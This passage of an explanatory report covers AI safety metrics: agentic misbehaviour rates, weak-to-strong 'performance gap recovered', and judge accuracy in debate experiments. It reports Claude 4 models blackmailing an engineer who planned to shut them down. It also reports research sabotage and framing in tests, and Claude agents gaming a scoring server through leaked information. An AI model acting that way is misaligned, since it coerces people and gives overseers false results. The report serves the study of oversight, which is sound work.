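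The work followed the discovery that some Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released in 2025, would blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. The model, working as an agent, learns that the engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behavior largely to the fact that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training took place in ordinary chat, whereas the test gave the model tools and left it to act by itself.

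Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured its average misbehaviour rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
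| A larger set of examples with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples worked with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set, although none of them showed the AI itself facing temptation. The way they were written resembles the 2022 revision stage. Claude drafted a reply to a user's dilemma, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

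In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. In separate tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on situations close to the test can lower the misbehaviour rate without making a model much safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on temptations similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while training on the advice examples gave the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, also showed this problem. It had trained on imitation tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

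According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on the imitation tests, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than its successors' scores. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out situations in which a model would take catastrophic action on its own.

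Nobody can place these rates on the same scale as the 2022 ratings, because the rates count harmful actions by an agent and the ratings record which chat reply people preferred. No model appears in both sets of results, which leaves no basis for converting between them. Running the 2022 assistants through the new tests would provide one only if models that behave well in chat also behave well as agents. The Claude 4 models are evidence that they may not, since Anthropic had considered their chat-based training sufficient for models that people used mainly in chat.

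Elo scores can keep rising after serious harm has disappeared, but a blackmail test can no longer rank models once several of them reach a rate of zero. Developers must then look for other situations in which those models still fail.

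## Performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training

An Elo score has no ceiling, so a harmlessness rating cannot tell a developer how much room for improvement is left. Performance gap recovered (PGR) can, because its formula contains both a floor and a ceiling:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student it trained scores 75%, and the ceiling model, trained on ground truth, scores 80%. The student has gained 15 of the 20 available points, so its PGR is 0.75, or 75%. PGR can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. A student scoring 58% would have a PGR of −0.1, and one scoring 82% would have a PGR of 1.1.

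### Three training runs for one number

Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the correct answers in one half and had it label the other. For yes-or-no questions, each label was a probability, such as 70% for "yes". In the second run, they trained the student on these labels, and in the third, they trained the ceiling model. They scored all three models on a separate test set.

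The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The language task used 22 benchmarks converted into yes-or-no questions, with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the chess task, a model had to find the best next move in a puzzle. The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer. Reward modelling is a step in RLHF, so it is the closest of the three tasks to alignment practice.

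### Results from 2023

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the share of the gap they recovered varied greatly.

| Task | Ordinary training on weak labels | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training in steps: higher, especially for large students |
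| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies: 10 to 20 points higher |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks, but in chess, larger students of the same supervisor recovered less. These results therefore don't clearly predict how much of the gap a student far more capable than those tested would recover.

The improvement from 25% to nearly 80% is the median across the language benchmarks, for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It came from what Burns and colleagues call an auxiliary confidence loss. In ordinary training, the student moves towards the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, it moves towards a mixture:

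target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and its weight, α, rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 30%, ordinary training would pull the student up towards 70%. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. The method assumes that half of the student's answers should count as "yes", which is reasonable on benchmarks with equal numbers of each answer. Where the gap between the models was small, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

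For chess, the researchers trained models of increasing size in steps. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, with two intermediate models in each chain. This helped most where training the final model directly on the supervisor's labels had worked worst. In preliminary tests, the method brought only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling.

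For reward modelling, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. This extra training also helps a model trained on ground truth, so the paper gave the ceiling model the same training before computing PGR. The paper did not train an assistant with any of these reward models, so its results leave open whether an assistant would learn to exploit the errors that remained.

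Burns and colleagues also measured how much the students lost by training for too long. When the gap between the models was wide, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes well before it had seen all the data once, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping each run at its best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks. Combined with the extra training on replies, this brought PGR in reward modelling to between 30% and 40%. But finding the best point requires the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues call this cheating and do not count it as a valid method. On the language benchmarks, stopping when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels, which doesn't require the correct answers, achieved only about a third of the gain.

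Ground truth can also influence a result indirectly, through the choice of methods. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they did not use the largest model or about half of the language benchmarks during development.

### Weaknesses of the ratio

Dividing by the gap makes PGR unstable when the gap is small. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the student scores about 80%, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the ceiling is 20 points above the supervisor, that margin is about 0.12 in PGR. If the ceiling is only 2 points above, it is about 1.2, which is more than the entire gap. Errors in measuring the floor and the ceiling add to the uncertainty.

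*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied PGR to models that answer correctly in one context and make deliberate errors in another. It warns that the values "can be noisy and heavy tailed", so it averages performance across datasets before computing the ratio. The order of these steps can change the result. For example, if a student recovers 10 points of a 20-point gap on one task and gains 2 points on another where the gap is only 1, its PGRs are 0.5 and 2. These average 1.25, as if the student had surpassed the ceiling overall. Adding up the points first gives 12 out of 21, or 0.57. Burns and colleagues used the median across tasks, which limits the effect of extreme values but doesn't show how badly a method does on its worst tasks.

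A high PGR does not imply high accuracy. If the supervisor scores 55% and the ceiling is 60%, a student that scores 59.5% has a PGR of 0.9 but still gets about two in five questions wrong. If the supervisor scores 80% and the ceiling is 95%, a student that scores 85% has a PGR of only 0.33, even though it is the better choice for anyone who has to rely on the answers. A weaker supervisor can also raise PGR without making the student more accurate. If the second supervisor scored 65% instead of 80%, the same student accuracy and ceiling would give a PGR of 0.67.

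The research group EleutherAI computed PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A student model can rank examples well and still have the wrong cutoff between "yes" and "no", so the two versions of PGR can differ.

The ceiling is a model's score, so it depends on how well that model was trained. In the first example above, the student scored 75%, the supervisor 60% and the ceiling model 80%. If better training had brought the ceiling model to 90%, the student's PGR would have been 0.5 instead of 0.75. Researchers who tune their own method carefully but neglect the ceiling model will report a PGR that is too high.

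Even a well-trained ceiling model may not reach the best possible performance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language benchmarks. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. On questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the students were still right 42.2% of the time, so they had learned something from their supervisors that the ceiling models had not learned from ground truth. Goel and colleagues therefore estimate a higher ceiling of 89.2%, for a student that made full use of both its supervisor's knowledge and the knowledge elicited by training on ground truth.

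The choice of floor matters as much. Before any training, the strong models in this experiment averaged 75.1%, which was below their "weak" supervisors, because the supervisors had already trained on the tasks. The same students therefore get three quite different scores:

| Floor | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (79.2%) | Strong model trained on ground truth (86.3%) | 0.46 |
| Supervisor (79.2%) | Higher estimate (89.2%) | 0.33 |
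| Strong model before training (75.1%) | Strong model trained on ground truth (86.3%) | 0.66 |

Only the top row follows the standard definition. The bottom row measures how much the training improved the student, which the standard definition leaves out. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Such a student can have a positive PGR even though training on the weak labels made it worse at chess.

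The correct answers used to train a weak supervisor could instead be used to train the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the two approaches with an outperforming ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained directly by the error of the weak-to-strong student. If the ratio is below 1, the strong model would have had a lower error without the weak supervisor, even if the PGR is high.

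A result may also hold only for the kind of data it was measured on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained weak-to-strong reward models on one type of preference data and tested them on others. On familiar data, the best method exceeded the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points. On unfamiliar data, it fell 5.45 points short of a strong model trained on correct labels for that data, and the alternatives fell 6 to 8 points short. Part of such a shortfall comes from the change in data rather than from weak supervision, since a model trained on correct labels from one domain also loses accuracy in another. But a developer who tested only on familiar data would conclude that the problem was solved.

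### How much the student owes to imperfect imitation

Weak-to-strong training teaches a student to imitate its supervisor's labels, but the student would have a PGR of 0 if it reproduced every label the supervisor would give, so the method works only because the student imitates imperfectly.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, express this as a limit on how good the student can become:

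student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √disagreement

Here C is a positive constant, and "disagreement" measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's. Training on weak labels reduces the disagreement, and so lowers the limit on how far the student can surpass its supervisor. The confidence loss fits this account, since it helps by letting the student disagree. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion with a different mathematical model. In that model, training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, so the student is not guaranteed to approach the right answers however much data it has. Both results are compatible with the experiments, in which students did surpass their supervisors, but they suggest that collecting more weak labels and training on them for longer will not close the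 rest of the gap.

Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Among 130 language models, they found that the more accurate ones tended to make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI models will have less to gain from each other's labels. Human supervisors may make different mistakes from AI models, which could help or hurt the student, depending on how easily it learns to copy them.

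Burns and colleagues raise this last possibility, which they call imitation saliency, as one of two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. Their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because pretraining had not taught them to predict a small language model's mistakes. Future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they will probably be very good at predicting what people think. If trained on labels from people, such a model might learn to say what a person would say, including the errors. PGRs measured with small models as supervisors would then be higher than those obtained with human supervisors.

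Their other concern is pretraining leakage. The GPT-4 models were pretrained on human writing that almost certainly covered much of what the benchmarks test, such as simple science questions, and on chess games by strong human players. The students may have needed only a hint to use knowledge that people had already demonstrated in this data. A superhuman model's most important abilities may have no such examples in its pretraining data, and could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tried once to rule out leakage, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models pretrained without labels. The students surpassed AlexNet by a wide margin, so students can outperform their supervisor without labelled examples in pretraining, at least in image recognition.

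Later work confirms that weak-to-strong generalization depends heavily on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of pretraining snapshots from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. In their mathematical model, a strong student without pretraining cannot learn a hard task even from correct labels, while a pretrained student improves until the supervisor's systematic errors stop it. The experiments do not separate knowledge that people demonstrated in the training text from knowledge that a model worked out for itself, so the concern about leakage remains.

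### Claude agents take on the problem

Researchers continued to use PGR despite these weaknesses. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three-run training procedure, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a PGR of 45% for debate. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports a PGR of 0.97 for a method that AI agents at Anthropic devised.

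The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Both are openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. The training data came from two collections of rated replies, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used further examples from these collections. It also used examples from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check that a method worked on unfamiliar data.

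To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work: ordinary training on weak labels, training only on labels the supervisor was confident about, a method that needs no weak labels, and reinforcement learning that teaches the student to write critiques for the supervisor. The best reached a PGR of 0.23.

Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace for running experiments, could read the others' findings on a shared forum, and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The correct labels stayed on the server. Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026),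 a shorter account of the work, agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

The agents had advantages over the two researchers, who spent a week tuning four existing methods. The agents could build on those implementations, had far more hours and were free to invent new methods. The experiment shows that agents can make rapid progress on a problem that can be scored automatically, but it does not show how well the researchers would have done with the same time and freedom.

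One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks inside a model for a signal that flips when a statement changes from true to false. The method looks for a signal in the student that flips when the two replies swap places. It compares the resulting judgements with the supervisor's labels and gives more weight to examples on which they agree. After training the student on those examples, it makes small random changes to the student and keeps moving in directions that make its choices more confident and more consistent under swapping. Finally, it combines the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

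Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as unreliable evidence of which reply is better. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of a given kind, then combines the label with the strong student's preference to calculate the probability that each reply is the better one. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method repeats the calculation with the improved student's predictions.

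The agents also exploited accidental patterns in the data, or information leaked by the scoring system, to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the old ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and says they do not invalidate the results. Wen and colleagues had chosen the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to game than their mathematics and coding data.

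Repeated scoring can inflate a result even without such tricks. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test set in effect became a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. The best of many submissions probably owes part of its score to luck, and agents that keep whatever scores well are indirectly using the correct answers. Burns and colleagues' cheating gain similarly came from using ground truth to choose when to stop training.

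### Transfer to other tasks and to production

A method that scored well on the chat test by luck should do badly on other tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They adjusted settings for the new data but did not change the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the performance gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much worse for code.

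The 0.94 is good evidence that the 0.97 was not mainly luck. But all these tests used the same two small models, and the ranking of methods could change with larger ones. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with small models, but they think these might work with more capable ones. They also warn that ideas discovered on large models might not work on small ones.

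They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production, and Anthropic's shorter account also describes the tested method as the agents' most effective. But the full report identifies the tested method as the one that treats weak labels as unreliable reports, which had a PGR of 0.78. If that is correct, nobody has yet reported how the method that scored 0.97 performs in production.

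The 0.5 points are not a PGR either. If they were measured from the supervisor's level, they would be half of a 1-point gap but a twentieth of a 10-point gap. Without the floor and ceiling for Sonnet, the production result cannot be put on the same scale as the Qwen results, even though both come from work on the same problem.

### What a PGR near 1 means

Wen and colleagues report a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97. Taken at face value, this means that a four-billion-parameter student model did almost as well on these tests as it would have done with correct labels. PGR alone does not give the student's accuracy, because 0.97 could mean recovering 97% of a 5-point gap or of a 30-point one.

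It also does not show that the weak supervisor's labels were responsible. Burns and colleagues wanted to know how far a student could generalise beyond flawed labels. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed any method of getting the strong model to perform, whether or not it relied on such generalisation. Much of the guidance in the CCS method comes from the student's own consistency, and the weak labels are one of several other sources. This is no drawback for someone who only wants accurate answers, but it means that 0.97 and the 80% from 2023 measure success at somewhat different problems. The models and data also differ.

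Methods that depend on a model's internal signals can also fail when the data is less tidy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several related methods on Llama 3.1 models under three realistic complications. Some datasets had a feature that was more noticeable than the truth, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed with an answer. In others, almost all the training examples had the same label, as they would if malicious code were rare. The rest mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of these, and combining methods only partly helped.

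When the task is to compare two replies, researchers can present each pair in both orders so that both labels appear equally often. This does not stop a student from relying on misleading features. It could consistently prefer the longer or more flattering reply, and a method that rewards consistency would strengthen that preference.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the failure in production was an elicitation failure rather than a fundamental limitation. This explanation fits the method, which uses the strong model's own preferences to help correct weak labels. On the production data, those preferences were too faint to correct much. The researchers asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they did not try this. Because the trial used a single method and a simple way of reading the model's preferences,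 it is weak evidence that the approach cannot work at scale.

Still, weak-to-strong training is meant to bring out what a strong model knows, so failing to do so is a failure of the current method, even if a better prompt would fix it. Wen and colleagues also offer an explanation less favorable to the method, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets on which the agents found them. Better prompts should restore the gain on Sonnet if the problem was elicitation, but not if the method depends on peculiarities of the Qwen models and the chat data.

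Wen and colleagues recommend that future agents work on several domains at once and that researchers then test the results on entirely new datasets. Testing on unfamiliar data from the same domain is not enough. On their mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also scored well on the test questions meant to expose them, because those questions contained the same patterns.

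## Judge accuracy in debate experiments

Unlike PGR, judge accuracy has no floor or ceiling in its formula. A judge who scores 88% with debate might have scored 85% without it, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much debate helped. Debate researchers therefore have to choose a comparison, and they have chosen different ones.

### Hidden stories and verified quotes

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a setup that later studies often copy. The questions were hard ones from QuALITY, the collection of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues had used for sandwiching, and each was reduced to two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, usually about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge could not. This information asymmetry makes the judge a non-expert.

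The researchers assigned each debater an answer. In each of three rounds, the debaters each wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quote as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

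In the consultancy baseline, the single consultant could write 300 words per round, so the judge received as much argument as in a debate. The researchers ran each consultancy twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The model judge in these results was also GPT-4-Turbo.

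| What the judge has | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

Human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models themselves (p = 0.048). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Being able to question the debaters did not make human judges more accurate. Human judges judged only 47 questions, but the model judges, which were tested on 400, also did clearly better with debate.

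Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over no help, both for the model judge and for people. Compared with consultancy, it raised the model's accuracy by 22 points and people's by 10. Debate therefore helps people as much as the model when the baseline is no help, but less than half as much when the baseline is consultancy. The comparisons differ because consultancy itself raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by 6.

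### What consultancy measures

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. To simulate this, they made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant may be right much more often, so judge accuracy in consultancy does not estimate how well ordinary supervision works.

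The debaters were people, most of them members of a university debate team, and they also took turns as judges. Judges could end a session whenever they liked but lost a few points for each extra round. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy only after several months of collecting debates.

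When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was a weaker debater than the students. It quoted less of the story, often repeated quotes it had already used, and seldom answered its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

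Debate's lead over consultancy therefore depends partly on how well the consultant lies. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern among models. When they made arguments more persuasive by selecting from more drafts, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This favours debate as a method for supervising future models, which may lie well. It also means that a lead of 10 or 22 points is specific to the consultant used in that experiment.

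In consultancy, unlike in debate, the judge hears only one side and nobody answers the consultant's arguments. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael separated these two differences in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by adding two stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers combine the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants before deciding, but neither consultant responds to the other.

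| Method | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points on both sets of questions. Its lead over double consultancy is 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. Most of debate's apparent benefit in this experiment comes from the judge hearing both sides, and only the rest can come from the debaters' replies to each other.

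Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the baseline in another way, by having the consultant defend the answer it would have chosen itself. They call this open consultancy. In tasks with a hidden text, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 88% instead of 50%. They compared this with open debate, in which one debater defends its own choice and the other opposes it. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, whereas with assigned answers they were more accurate with debate.

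That average does not separate out the cases that matter most for oversight, those in which the consultant had chosen the wrong answer. Judges usually believed it anyway. They caught the error far more often in open debate, though they also sometimes rejected a right answer. Because the consultant was seldom wrong, the cases where judges rightly believed it outweighed the missed errors in the overall accuracy.

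### When the judge can see the evidence

Two earlier experiments at New York University found no benefit from debate. In the first, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions and to pick out short supporting quotes. Then 194 crowdworkers, who could see the whole story, had 90 seconds to answer each question. About half the questions had wrong options that met both of the study's tests for being tempting. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes added, and 71.7% with both quotes and arguments added. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

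In the earlier experiment, the writers worked independently, so neither side answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals, raised the time limit to five minutes and let judges abstain. Counting abstentions as failures, judges who saw the story and quotes were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. On the questions judges answered, accuracy was about 81% without arguments and 78% with them.

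Khan and colleagues reported a 28-point gain two years after these null results, but they measured it against a different baseline. The judges in the earlier experiments could skim the story and, in the closest comparison, already had the quotes. The unaided judges in the later experiment had only the question and the two answers, so the 28-point gain includes everything a judge can learn from reading a few relevant passages.

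Khan and colleagues also tested quotes and arguments separately. Their model judge was less accurate when debaters could only argue, and more accurate when they could only quote, than when they could do both. Both research groups thus found that quotes helped judges and that adding arguments to them did not. Debate may still explain some of the benefit, because each side has a reason to find the passages that its opponent leaves out. But selecting evidence from a hidden text is a narrower achievement than helping a judge recognize a bad argument.

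To test the broader claim, researchers need tasks where the judge has all the information and lacks only ability. Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three had a text hidden from the judge. Five had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the last combined questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, and the judges were the same model and three less capable ones.

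Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every type of task. On the tasks with a hidden text, it also beat the judge working alone, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest model. Giving the judge the text worked better still. Where no text was hidden, the comparison with the judge working alone had no consistent winner:

| Judge, on text-only tasks with nothing hidden | Debate compared with the judge alone |
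|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

On the questions with images, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). The one positive result in the table is weak evidence, since with four judges tested there is a fair chance of getting one p-value below 0.05 by luck. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two judges in the middle are the most informative, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. They also suspect that training on ordinary questions and answers prepares models poorly for judging debates, so judges with some practice at it might do better.

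The same experiment can thus support opposite conclusions, depending on the baseline. In every setting, judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to lie half the time, but they were reliably more accurate with debate than when answering alone only where the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

### Scoring labels with macro-F1

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal removed the hidden text and the forced lying in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, a model called the proposer solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides for itself whether the solution is right and explains why. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution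 and there is no critic.

The judge's labels could serve as rewards in training, and accuracy can be a misleading score for them. If most solutions are right, a judge who approves everything will be accurate without detecting a single error. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. For each class, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

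For the class "correct", TP (true positives) is the number of right solutions the judge approves, FP (false positives) is the number of wrong solutions it approves, and FN (false negatives) is the number of right solutions it rejects. The same formula applies to the class "incorrect", where TP is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, FP is the number of right solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of wrong solutions it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

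Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and two judges label them:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The judges are equally accurate, but their macro-F1 scores are 24 points apart. The researchers avoided accuracy as a metric because they found that one-sided consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, as Judge A does.

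They tested five pairs of models. The gains below are the macro-F1 with debate minus the macro-F1 with consultancy, in percentage points.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | below 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | below 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | below 0.001 |
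| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.93 |

In the three successful pairs, debate mostly helped judges stop approving wrong solutions. The F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for incorrect solutions and by only 4 to 7 points for correct ones.

When the judge had a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain from debate over consultancy was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, still with p below 0.001. The debate score hardly changed, but the consultancy score rose. The original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, which led it to reject many correct solutions, according to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal account of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy score.

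Their account also gives an example of a useful critic. In one problem, a program had to build a tree (a branching network) with n points whose branch sizes added up to a required total s. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but it should have rejected all totals below 2n − 1, the smallest possible. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave the example of n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The judge checked this and rejected the program.

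In one failure from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge replied, incorrectly, that the code treated zero as a special case, and approved the program with high confidence. This judge seemed to check less when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the researchers found that it had done its own checking in 82% of those reached with consultancy but only 31% of those reached with debate.

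Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of the two conditions. The need for a better critic is consistent with the earlier result for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gained nothing from debates between copies of itself.

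### Change from prior belief

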